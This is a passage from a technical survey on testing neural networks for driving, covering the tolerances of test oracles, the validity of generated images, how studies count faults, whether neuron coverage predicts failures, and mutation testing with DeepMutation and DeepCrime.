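|---|---|---|---|
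| 1 | 0.06 | 6.1° | yes |
| 4 | 0.24 | 12.2° | yes |
| 5 | 0.30 | 13.7° | no |
| 10 | 0.60 | 19.4° | no |

The network steers the wrong way at every setting, but the frame passes at λ = 5, the value used for the paper's main results. The rule also allows larger errors from less accurate networks. At λ = 5, it allows an error of up to 12.5 degrees for Rambo, whose MSE is 0.05, and up to 17.7 degrees for Epoch, whose MSE is 0.10. An error of 15 degrees would therefore count as wrong for Rambo but not for Epoch.

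Some alterations change the correct answer. For example, the old label may no longer apply to a frame rotated by 30 degrees. For single alterations other than rain and fog, the team therefore kept only the settings at which the network's MSE stayed within a second limit, ε, of its original value. This removes many false alarms but can also remove real failures. If a network failed on nearly every brightened frame, its MSE would rise sharply, and the filter would discard that brightness setting.

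With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from the guided search and 330 from other single alterations. At the same ε, the total would be 39,690 for λ = 1 and 3,464 for λ = 10. The number of errors therefore depends on the chosen tolerance as much as on the networks.

The team inspected the reported errors by eye and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false positives, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. We would expect such a wide tolerance to produce few false positives, but it also lets real errors pass, and the team did not count those.

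Tian and colleagues also report that neuron coverage is correlated with steering angle, and treat this as support for using coverage to guide tests. Across individual images, the rank correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three are statistically significant, but the first two are very weak and have the opposite sign from the third. Epoch's strong correlation shows only that the number of active neurons varies with the direction and sharpness of the turn, which could happen whether or not the network steers correctly.

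### Images that no camera would record

An oracle's verdict is useful only if the input image is valid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. A picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still name an animal. An image can look unrealistic and still be valid. An altered image can also be valid but no longer show what the original did, so an output that doesn't match the original label may be correct.

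They tested five generators, including DeepXplore, which they adapted to test a single network. Each produced 100 misclassified images from handwritten fives, 100 from fives in photographs of house numbers and 20 from photographs of pizza, except that DeepJanus could not handle photographs of objects. Two people judged every image, and the study left out those on which they disagreed about validity. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their original label:

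| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

For house numbers, Sinvad reported 100 failures. The two judges agreed on whether 74 of them were valid and accepted 67 of those, but only about six still showed a five. In most of the others, the generator had turned the five into another digit. Counting all 100 as failures would have greatly overstated the network's errors.

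Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's own training data and reject images that the autoencoder rebuilds poorly. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected at least 60 of the 75 handwritten digits from DeepXplore that people accepted, mostly because the background was no longer pure black, but on photographs they accepted everything, including meaningless patchworks.

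Neither validator checks whether the label still applies. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left such validators out for this reason and used 364 human assessors instead. Newer generators still need this kind of check. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 44% of the digits (11 of 25) from an unrestricted generator. The best setting raised this to 80%, though the samples were small.

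None of these figures comes from driving images, but *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) covers driving, using image generators to change the surroundings in a scene. Measured against human judgments, its automatic validator wrongly accepted 3% of the altered images and discarded 18% of the valid ones. This balance is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but the discarded images may include difficult scenes that a tester would want to keep.

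Generated video can go wrong in more ways because objects also have to move plausibly. Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, examined clips made from text descriptions and found cyclists whose bicycles vanished and reappeared, cars sliding sideways and contradictory lane markings. They built a program that scores each clip for such problems. At the recommended threshold, it kept roughly half of the clips.

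Filtering the clips clearly made them more useful for training. Adding unfiltered clips to a set of real images lowered an object detector's average precision from 42.0 to 39.4, while adding filtered clips raised it to 44.5. The evidence that filtering can identify valid tests is much weaker, because the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.

Their list of implausible behaviour also includes pedestrians walking in the middle of the road. The victim in Tempe was crossing a road away from any crosswalk, and a filter that strictly enforced this rule could remove such a scene. However, Xiang and colleagues ask the video generators for jaywalkers, so they evidently want some of these scenes. This makes validation difficult, because a validator has to distinguish impossible events from possible ones that should not happen.

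A generated video can look realistic and still be wrong. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) notes that the standard scores measure visual realism, and that recent studies also recommend checking the objects and events in a video. Simulated traffic can also be hard to judge. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) explains that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has no expert demonstrations to compare with generated movements.

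### What studies mean by "fault"

Even with a good oracle and valid images, studies disagree about what to count. Researchers use the word "fault" in at least four ways:

| Meaning | What the study counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image | Each image on which a small, deliberate change makes the network fail | The change may never occur on a road |
| Any misprediction | Each wrong output | One defect can cause thousands |
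| Cluster of mispredictions | Each group of similar failing images | The number depends on how the study groups them |
| Defect from a bug report | Each mistake that developers found in real code or data | Developers report only what they notice |

According to Guo and colleagues, studies of coverage-guided test generation most often count the inputs that reveal errors. This measure is simple, but a test generator can raise the count by finding the same problem repeatedly. Counting adversarial images has the same drawback. Riccio and Tonella also consider tiny pixel changes more relevant to security than to ordinary operation, because they rarely occur unless the camera malfunctions.

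Grouping similar failures into clusters comes closer to identifying the underlying defects. Riccio and Tonella cite work by Attaoui and colleagues, who grouped failing images by shared features and asked people to identify the common cause. Showing five images per group was no worse for this than showing 10 to 15. However, similar images can fail for different reasons, and one defect can cause failures in scenes that look very different.

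The choice can reverse a study's conclusion. These totals come from DeepTest's results at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, and the last column counts how many of the nine alterations produced errors, leaving out the guided search:

| Network | Errors | Alterations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 4,854 | 5 |
| Chauffeur | 1,092 | 6 |
| Epoch | 393 | 8 |

Rambo is by far the worst network if every misprediction counts as a fault, but it is the best, and Epoch the worst, if all errors from one type of alteration count as one fault. Neither ranking is reliable, because the tolerance differs between networks and the ε filter may have hidden some alterations. But both columns use the same errors, so the reversal comes entirely from how faults are counted.

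Fog alone accounts for 4,112 of Rambo's errors. These could all come from one defect, such as a lack of foggy training images, or from several. Tian and colleagues did not trace them to a cause, but they retrained Epoch with about two-thirds of a set of artificially foggy and rainy frames. On the remaining frames, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. This suggests that a gap in the training data caused many of Epoch's separate errors, at least in artificial fog and rain.

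## Whether coverage predicts failures found

Testers use coverage because they expect test sets with higher coverage to expose more failures. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups checked this, mostly on image classifiers and DAVE-2 steering networks, and most found little support for it. The results are dated in that the networks were far smaller than a commercial driving stack of 2026, but measuring the link between coverage and failures poses the same problems in larger networks.

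### More tests raise both numbers

A score that counts goals met can only rise when a tester adds tests, and so can the number of failures. A large test set will therefore usually beat a small one on both, even if coverage and failures have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that each image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting any given coverage goal and, independently, a 2% chance of making the network fail. For n images:

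```
expected coverage = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^n
expected failures = 0.02 × n
```

We would expect 39.4% coverage and 10 failures with 500 images, and 63.2% coverage and 20 failures with 1,000. Coverage appears to predict failures here only because both depend on the number of images.

Ma and colleagues doubled the number of tests when they added adversarial examples, so the extra tests alone could have raised coverage. Chen and colleagues compared adding adversarial examples with adding the same number of ordinary photographs, using ResNet-20, a network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A random half of the test photographs reached 58.53% multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack raised this to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 test photographs instead raised it to 64.50%. The network classifies about 91% of ordinary photographs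 correctly, so they increased coverage slightly more than the adversarial examples did while causing far fewer failures.

### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues compared only test sets with the same number of inputs, to remove the effect of test set size. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, two of them for steering, and seven coverage criteria. For each network and each method of altering inputs, they drew 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and altered inputs in random proportions. Repeating this with sets of 100 and 500 inputs made little difference.

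They then calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of altered or failing inputs. A value of 1 means that both measures rank the 500 sets in the same order, −1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and values near 0 mean no consistent relation. They called correlations moderate from 0.4 and strong from 0.7 upward.

The neuron criteria correlated poorly with the share of altered inputs. Multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in 1 of 29 comparisons and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, with at least a moderate positive correlation in 5 of 29. Chen and colleagues explain that altered inputs mostly produce neuron outputs in the same regions as ordinary inputs, so these criteria can't distinguish the two.

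The likelihood version of surprise coverage reached at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine networks, but this depended heavily on its upper bound. Lowering the bound to leave out the most surprising tenth of inputs changed the correlation for ResNet-20 under one attack from 0.71 to −0.86. The bound is meant to exclude irrelevant images, but one set too low also excludes many of the failures.

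With ordinary inputs only, no criterion correlated even moderately with failures on any network, and 45 of 61 results were not statistically significant. For one DAVE-2 network, surprise coverage correlated with failures at 0.97 when some images had patches over them, and at 0.07 when all images were ordinary. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary inputs cause few failures, so the share of failures hardly differs between input sets.

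This problem remains even when failures are common. The CIFAR-100 network misclassified almost 29% of ordinary photographs, but the share in random sets of 1,000 would nearly always lie between 26% and 31%. An experiment with so little variation can hardly detect a relation between coverage and failures, so the result for ordinary inputs gives little evidence against coverage. This gap is serious because a car's cameras mostly capture ordinary images. The Hyundai study avoided the problem by comparing individual images instead of whole sets, and in that comparison surprise was correlated with how well the network performed.

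### The 2023 revision

A later version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reached more favourable conclusions. It used ten combinations of dataset and network and added importance-driven coverage as an eighth criterion. Each test set had 800 inputs, of which between 0 and 70% caused failures, and the sets for ordinary classifiers included inputs from every class.

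In most cases, the neuron criteria did not predict the share of failures on classifiers. Multisection coverage usually fell as failures increased. Failing inputs were concentrated in the sections near the ends of each neuron's range, leaving other sections empty. An additional experiment on one network and one attack gave a correlation of −0.54 for sign-sign coverage.

The correlations for steering were stronger, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the finer measure of error. However, the two versions disagree about what appears to be the same DAVE-2 network, with the same file size and almost identical accuracy. Each cell gives the rank correlation between coverage and failures:

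| Criterion | Patches, 2020 | Patches, 2023 | Lighting, 2020 | Lighting, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.86 | −0.76 |
| Top-k | 0.14 | 0.70 | −0.87 | −0.80 |
| Multisection | −0.01 | 0.81 | −0.43 | 0.88 |
| Boundary | 0.44 | 0.77 | −0.67 | 0.86 |
| Strong activation | 0.53 | 0.77 | −0.65 | 0.86 |
| Surprise (likelihood) | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

As failures increased, neuron coverage rose when patches hid parts of the image but fell when the lighting changed. A tester would therefore need to know what kind of failure to expect before interpreting a high coverage score.

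For altered lighting, the correlations for three other criteria changed sign between the versions. The team had changed the size of the test sets, the way they mixed inputs, and some of the software. In 2020 they wrote their own code for these three criteria, while in 2023 they started from the original developers' code and discussed possible problems in it with some of those developers. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures which change caused the reversal, but a correlation of 0.88 is not much use if a similar experiment gives −0.43.

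The main positive result is that neuron coverage tended to rise with the number of classes in the test set. Yan and colleagues varied that number while holding the share of failures at 50%. Across six classifiers, the correlations were between 0.65 and 1.00, although each came from only ten median values. Surprise coverage had no consistent positive relation with the number of classes.

The correlation between neuron coverage and the share of failures ranged from 0.38 to 0.96 when each test set contained only a tenth of the classes, compared with −0.64 to 0.40 when all classes were present.

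Whether a failure raises coverage can depend on what else is in the test set. Suppose a test set contains only stop signs and the network mistakes one for a speed limit sign. That image probably activates some neurons that normally respond to speed limit signs but not to the other stop signs, so coverage rises. If the set already contained speed limit signs, those neurons would already be covered, and the same failure would not raise coverage.

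Yan and colleagues therefore suggest using neuron criteria to generate tests from one class at a time, then using surprise coverage to find more failures from the resulting varied set. They tried the first step on digits and found more failures when the starting images came from fewer classes. They left the steering networks out of both experiments on variety because steering has no classes. Sets containing only left bends or only night scenes might behave similarly, but this would need its own experiment.

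### Coverage as a target

So far, coverage has been a measurement on finished test sets. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, made it a goal of the program that generates the tests. They started with sets of 100 images and altered them with two attack programs, to which they added a term that pushes the neurons in a layer towards equal outputs. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the program minimises:

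```
λ-weighted objective = attack loss + size of the change
                       + λ × unevenness of the layers' outputs
```

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary attack, and the team raised λ as far as 100,000. Different settings produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks: four for digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two versions of DAVE-2. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds for neuron coverage give 64 correlations with the number of failures found. The team also reports 64 results for the balance of the outputs and 64 for the naturalness of the images, which it did not study on the digit networks:

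| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of the network's outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive results for failures came from one attack on one digit-recognition network. The correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30 on one DAVE-2 network and stayed between −0.10 and 0.10 on the other. The team divided steering angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counted an output in the wrong interval as a failure. An error of 0.1 degrees could therefore count as a failure if it crossed a boundary, while an error of 1.9 degrees might not if it stayed within an interval.

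Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two standard scores for generated images. One is higher when a separate network recognises the images confidently and the images cover many kinds of object. The other measures how much the altered images differ from the originals. Balance measures how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the possible outputs. For a network that classifies digits, it is highest when the network predicts each of the ten digits equally often and zero when it always predicts 3. They found that some classes activate more neurons than others, so a program that alters images to increase coverage tends to push them towards those classes.

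Failures fell because a search with two goals often does worse on each of them. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average with λ = 0, 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000. DeepXplore's neuron term had already reduced the number of disagreements by about a tenth. These results are good evidence against making coverage the target of a search, but much weaker evidence about test sets that reach high coverage in other ways, such as by including recordings of many different roads.

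The added term did not even reliably increase coverage. On one DAVE-2 network, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was on average a relative 16% lower than on the original images. Pushing neurons towards their layer's average can bring the most active ones below a high threshold.

Other work looked at whether coverage helps to choose images for retraining. Shenao Yan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a coverage-driven method was less effective than a gradient-based one. Yang and colleagues repeated and extended that study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). In the 2023 revision, Ming Yan and colleagues say that Yang's study further confirms the negative findings on coverage, judged by the quality of the retrained networks.

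### Detecting people in crowds

The experiment closest to a car's perception stage used YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) trained it on 10,000 images of crowded scenes to find people, and kept another 5,000 for finding failures. They altered these images either with ordinary changes, such as brightness and cropping, or with an adversarial attack.

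An altered image counted as a bug if it cut the detector's average precision to 60% or less of its value on the original, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. Some runs also required the altered image to have higher coverage than the original. The team added the bugs to the training data and retrained the detector, which produced eight models with the coverage requirement and two without it for each kind of alteration. Here are the average relative improvements in precision:

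| Test images | Ordinary changes, with coverage | Ordinary changes, without | Attack, with coverage | Attack, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.3% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage requirement didn't improve the results further. The models trained without it did slightly better in five of the six comparisons, but this doesn't show that coverage was harmful. The two models trained without it on ordinary changes improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on adversarial images, and the gap between them is much larger than the gap between the averages with and without the requirement.

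The original detector's results are a more direct check. On clean images, its precision was 43.5% and its neuron coverage, at a threshold of 0.25, was 64.8%. Adversarial images cut precision to 28.7% and raised coverage to 69.3%. Corrupted images cut precision even more, to 25.3%, but lowered coverage to 63.7%. A tester who chose the set with the highest coverage would therefore have missed the set with the lowest precision.

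### Failures, faults and altered images

These studies measure failing inputs or lost precision, not the defects that cause them. If a varied test set has higher coverage and fewer failures, but those failures have more causes, such a study will report a negative correlation between coverage and failures, even though a developer would learn more from that set.

The result on classes makes this a practical concern, since neuron coverage does seem to respond to variety. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether different failures came from the same bug, because checking would take a huge amount of manual work. Their results therefore rule out neuron coverage as a general predictor of how often the network fails on a test set, but not as a predictor of how many distinct faults the set exposes.

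The correlation depends just as much on which altered images a study uses. When a study mixes ordinary and adversarial inputs, most of the failures come from the adversarial ones, so a high correlation may show only that the criterion detects altered images. In the 2023 results for AlexNet, another CIFAR-10 network, boundary coverage had a correlation of 0.80 with failures under one attack and −0.34 under Carlini and Wagner's. The first attack is not designed to keep its changes small, so it more easily pushes neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. Yan and colleagues warn that some of the resulting images may be irrelevant to the task, which would make the high correlation meaningless.

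Coverage has not been shown to predict ordinary failures any better. Pavlitskaya and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Li and colleagues that found no correlation between neuron criteria and the number of misclassified ordinary images. They also cite Dong and colleagues, who compared coverage with robustness across 100 networks and found that networks with high coverage were not necessarily more robust, and that retraining that raised coverage did not necessarily improve robustness. The criteria correlated with one another, so agreement among several of them does not independently confirm that a test set is good.

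In *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) examined how realistic changes to images affect both neuron coverage and a steering network's output. Realistic changes avoid part of the problem with attacks. But the output can change without being wrong, so linking coverage to failures in such a study requires an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct.

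### In defence of coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues found a lack of correlation and warn against using neuron coverage as the objective when generating tests, but they do not claim that it is useless. A coverage report can still be useful as a list of things to investigate. In the toy steering network, noticing that neuron h3 is inactive leads a tester to sunny images, which helps whether or not coverage predicts failures in general. But the results undermine a rule such as "stop testing at 90% coverage", because that rule assumes the percentage itself measures how well the network has been tested.

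Code coverage has a similar weakness. Yan and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness once they controlled for the number of tests. Another study, of C and C++ programs, found a correlation only in some cases. Engineers still use code coverage, so defenders of neuron coverage can reasonably object to holding it to a higher standard.

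The comparison with code coverage has limits because a neuron that stays below its threshold can still affect the output, unlike a line of code that never runs. A low but positive correlation is also less of a problem than one that is positive in some lighting conditions and negative in others.

The most constructive defence is that the two families of criteria serve different purposes: neuron criteria measure the variety of the tests, and surprise coverage points to failures. The 2023 data for classifiers fit this division fairly well. It remains a hypothesis for driving, because the experiments on variety did not include steering, and surprise coverage works only with a suitable upper bound, which nobody can choose reliably in advance.

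### Work since 2025

Newer work has refined the doubts about coverage more than removed them. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) applied metamorphic testing to the criteria themselves. Judged by correlation, some criteria were useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is, which agrees with the 2023 result on variety. But the same criteria were not robust enough when the team analysed the stability of their scores. Guo and colleagues' list of open problems and the 2026 dispute over NLC show that the question is still unsettled.

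Software is another obstacle, as the reversed signs for DAVE-2 suggest. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that runs many of the competing measures through one interface. It includes neuron coverage and four of its variants, both versions of surprise, input distribution coverage, a measure of how well tests cover the boundaries between classes, and two kinds of mutation score. The user supplies a network, test data and a settings file, and ADEPT does the preparatory work, such as recording each neuron's range on the training data. It stores these results for reuse and reports each score with its main settings and running time.

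Kao and colleagues built ADEPT because the existing programs are hard to install and compare, and some measures have no public code. They cite recent interviews in which industrial practitioners described the same difficulties. ADEPT currently works with networks built in Keras, a common software library, and Kao and colleagues do not test whether any of the scores predicts failures. Shared code would make such a test easier to repeat, because two teams could rule out differences in how they calculate coverage. They would still have to choose the thresholds and bounds, and collect enough ordinary failures with known causes to compare the scores against.

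## How mutation testing works for neural networks

Mutation testing of the braking rule meant changing one comparison sign at a time and checking whether the tests noticed, but a network's code has hardly any comparison signs. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, nevertheless tried an ordinary mutation tool on the training scripts of five networks, one of which predicts steering angles. Of the tool's 389 mutants, they discarded 68 that skipped the training or falsified its results, and another 176 crashed. The largest available test set killed only 50 of the remaining 145. Researchers have therefore designed changes specifically for networks. They also had to deal with the fact that training the same code twice on the same data usually produces two different networks, a problem that ordinary programs rarely have.

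### Making the mutants

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the original network and run the tests on it.
2. Make mutants by changing the training data, the training code or the trained network.
3. Run the tests on every mutant.
4. Apply a *killing rule*, which decides from the outputs whether the tests distinguish the mutant from the original.
5. Compute the mutation score.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, from a team led by the first author of DeepGauge, adapted this procedure to networks. They defined 16 *mutation operators*, or recipes for making a mutant. Eight act before training and eight change a network that is already trained. The table shows some of them, along with one from a later program called DeepCrime:

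| Operator | Stage | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | before training | gives some training images wrong labels |
| Missing data | before training | deletes some training images |
| Layer removal | before training | deletes a layer from the code that defines the network |
| Lower learning rate (DeepCrime) | before training | makes each weight update smaller |
| Gaussian fuzzing | after training | adds random noise to weights |
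| Neuron effect blocking | after training | sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero |
| Neuron switch | after training | swaps two neurons in the same layer |

In the toy steering network, blocking h2 changes its output weight from 20 to 0, so the car goes straight on image A instead of steering 8 degrees to the right. Deleting every left bend from the training data would be less direct, because the weight on h1 would keep its arbitrary starting value and the effect would depend on that value.

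Mutating a trained network takes almost no time, but each mutation made before training requires a new training run. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed and Makedonski (2026) cite a figure of more than 123 hours for creating and analysing pre-training mutants of one small digit-recognition network.

To keep the changes small, Ma and colleagues altered 1% of the training data, weights or neurons, and discarded any mutant that failed more than 20% of the tests that the original passed. They intended their operators only to show how well a test set detects differences, not to imitate human mistakes.

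### Operators from real faults

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) based *DeepCrime* on real mistakes made by developers. They went through three published collections of faults in deep learning software, which drew on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, code and bug reports from GitHub and, in one case, interviews with developers. They left out faults that crash the program, because a mutant that crashes can't be used to judge the quality of the tests.

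The three collections yielded 27, 5 and 3 operators, 35 in total. The DeepCrime program implements 24 of them. Ten of the other 11 change the network's layers, for example by removing one or changing its number of neurons. Humbatova and colleagues postponed these because changing one layer can force changes in others and cause crashes. Layer removal is therefore available in DeepMutation but not in this version of DeepCrime, despite being on the list of operators from real faults.

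Many mutation operators have a setting, such as the percentage of training images to delete. DeepCrime searches for the mildest setting that the tests can still detect. It tries the most extreme value first. If the tests kill that mutant, it tries the middle of the range and keeps halving the part that contains the boundary between killed and surviving mutants.

### Killing rules for a single network

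For an original network N, a mutant M and a test set T, the two simplest killing rules are:

```
any difference:  M is killed if some test t in T gives M(t) ≠ N(t)
new error:       M is killed if some test t in T has N(t) correct and M(t) wrong
```

Under the new-error rule, a mutant that improves the network can survive. Blocking h3 in the toy network corrects the steering on image C and changes nothing on images A and B. The any-difference rule counts this as a kill, but the new-error rule doesn't, because the original network was already wrong on image C.

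A large test set almost always contains at least one image that satisfies either rule. Ma and colleagues therefore count the classes in which a mutant makes new errors:

```
class-based score = sum over all mutants of the number of classes killed
                    / (number of mutants × number of classes)
```

A test kills a class of a mutant if the original network correctly assigns the test image to that class and the mutant does not. Suppose a network recognises four kinds of traffic sign, and the tests kill four classes of one mutant, two of another and none of a third. The class-based score is the share of classes killed across all three mutants, 6/12 = 50%. The score under the new-error rule is the share of mutants killed, 2/3 = 67%.

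To check the score, Ma and colleagues compared evenly mixed test sets with sets of the same size in which about 80% of the images came from one class. The mixed sets scored higher in every comparison, on two networks that classify digits and one that classifies small photographs. This is weak evidence that the score measures the ability to find faults, because the score counts killed classes. In a skewed set of 1,000 images, each of the other nine classes has only about 22 images that could kill it.

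A steering network has no classes, so Ma and colleagues suggest using an error margin instead. Jahangirova and Tonella tried this on their steering network, counting a mutant as killed if its angle on at least one image was off by more than 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 in the dataset's units. Every mutant was killed in every run at all three margins. The original network would also have counted as killed at the two smaller margins, because its mean squared error was 0.21 and at least one of its errors must therefore have been 0.46 or more.

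### Retraining unchanged code

Training is partly random. The weights start from random values, the procedure that adjusts them may make random choices, and some networks contain *dropout* layers, which switch off random neurons during training. Two networks trained from the same code can therefore give different answers to the same image.

The toy network shows how this defeats the simple rules, because its weight on h3 keeps its random starting value. Here are three trainings of identical code on identical data, with invented starting values:

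| Training | Weight on h3 | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | +8° | −8° | −4° |
| 2 | 5 | +8° | −8° | +11° |
| 3 | −2 | +8° | −8° | +6.8° |

If training 1 is the original, the any-difference rule counts trainings 2 and 3 as killed mutants, although neither contains a mutation. The new-error rule's result depends on which network is treated as the original. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, training 2 is correct on image C and training 1 is wrong, so training 1 counts as a killed mutant of training 2, but not the other way round.

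Comparing accuracy over a whole test set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Jahangirova and Tonella gave random wrong labels to 5% or 10% of the images in one class of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by more than one percentage point in some runs but not others, so a 1% threshold would count the change as a kill only in some runs.

### Comparing many trainings

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed training both the original and the mutant many times and comparing the two groups statistically:

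```
M is killed if  p < 0.05  and  d >= 0.2

d = difference between the two groups' mean accuracies
    / standard deviation between trainings
```

Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect, and d is Cohen's d, which measures the difference in standard deviations. Suppose 20 models trained from the original get 90 of 100 images right on average, 20 trained from the mutant get 88, and the standard deviation in each group is 2. Then d = 2/2 = 1 and p is about 0.003, so the tests kill the mutant. Retraining unchanged code could still produce a false kill, but in at most about one comparison in 20.

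Humbatova and colleagues also trained each network 20 times but raised the limit on d to 0.5. This hardly matters when comparing accuracies, because with two groups of 20, an ordinary t-test gives p below 0.05 only when d is at least about 0.64. Any mutant that passes the limit on p therefore passes either limit on d.

The rule is harder to apply to steering. Jahangirova and Tonella compared the steering outputs directly to avoid choosing an error margin. If their test compares average outputs, as their description suggests, it could miss serious faults. A mutant of the toy network that confused left and right would steer −8 degrees on image A and +8 degrees on image B, so its average would be zero, the same as the original network's.

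### DeepCrime's score and the steering network

DeepCrime's mutation score compares the test set with the training set:

```
score for one operator = settings that both the test set and the training set kill
                         / settings that the training set kills
```

Suppose the training images kill every mutant that lost at least 5% of its training data, while the test images kill only those that lost at least 25%. If the largest possible deletion is 99%, the score for this operator is (0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.05) = 0.79. The overall score is the average over all operators.

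Humbatova and colleagues chose the training images as the reference because a network should be most sensitive to the data it learned from. But this choice excludes faults that the training data cannot reveal. For example, one of DeepCrime's operators changes how the starting weights are chosen, which in the toy network would change the weight on h3. The overcast training images could not reveal the change, so the mutant would not count, and a test set that included image C would get no credit for killing it.

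They then measured whether the score falls when the tests get worse. *Sensitivity* is the difference between the scores of a strong and a weak test set, divided by the score of the strong one. They compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that only changes trained networks:

| Network | DeepMutation++, weak / strong | Sensitivity | DeepCrime, weak / strong | Sensitivity |
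|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.05 / 0.06 | 14% | 0.12 / 1.00 | 88% |
| Speaker recognition | 0.06 / 0.08 | 27% | 0.47 / 0.85 | 45% |
| Steering | 0.19 / 0.20 | 3% | 0.00 / 0.77 | 100% |
| Direction of gaze | 0.28 / 0.33 | 17% | 0.62 / 0.93 | 33% |

The steering network learned to keep a simulated car in its lane. DeepCrime's score was 0.77 on the strong test set, which was the ordinary one of 2,432 images, and zero on the weak set of 1,000. This is the most impressive result in the table, but it is partly due to how the team chose the weak set. They kept the images on which the error varied most between 20 trainings of the original network. The killing rule compares a mutant's effect with this variation, so we would expect few kills on such images. The weak set may also include some of the most difficult scenes, which a safety engineer would not consider weak tests.

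The two programs also calculate their scores differently, so the gap in sensitivity may come partly from the scores instead of the operators. For DeepMutation++, the team calculated the share of mutants that each image kills and averaged it over all images. A later paper, *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), also cites evidence in the other direction. It reports that the same group's MUFF study found changes to trained networks to be more sensitive to the strength of the test set than changes before training.

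### How extra tests can lose a kill

The same 2025 report, co-written by all three creators of DeepCrime, describes a flaw in the statistical rule. Adding tests can make a killed mutant count as alive again, which violates monotonicity. Kim and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network and a mutant with a different batch size (the number of images used for each weight update) 20 times each. They applied the rule to growing test sets, from 100 to 10,000 images. The mutant counted as killed with 800 images but alive with 900.

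They explain that new tests on which the original and the mutant do equally well dilute the difference between them. This is part of the reason, but dilution alone is not enough. The invented example from above shows why, with 900 images added in two different ways:

| Test set | Original, mean correct | Mutant, mean correct | Standard deviation | d | p | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images | 90 | 88 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.003 | yes |
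| plus 900 that every network gets right | 990 | 988 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.003 | yes |
| plus 900 on which results vary | 900 | 898 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.54 | no |

In both larger test sets, the difference in accuracy shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.2. When every network gets the new images right, the variation between trainings shrinks just as much, so d and p stay the same. In the last row, both groups get 810 of the new images right on average, but this number varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 10, which hides the mutant's effect. The same would often happen with real driving images, because most test sets contain some scenes that a network gets right after one training and wrong after another.

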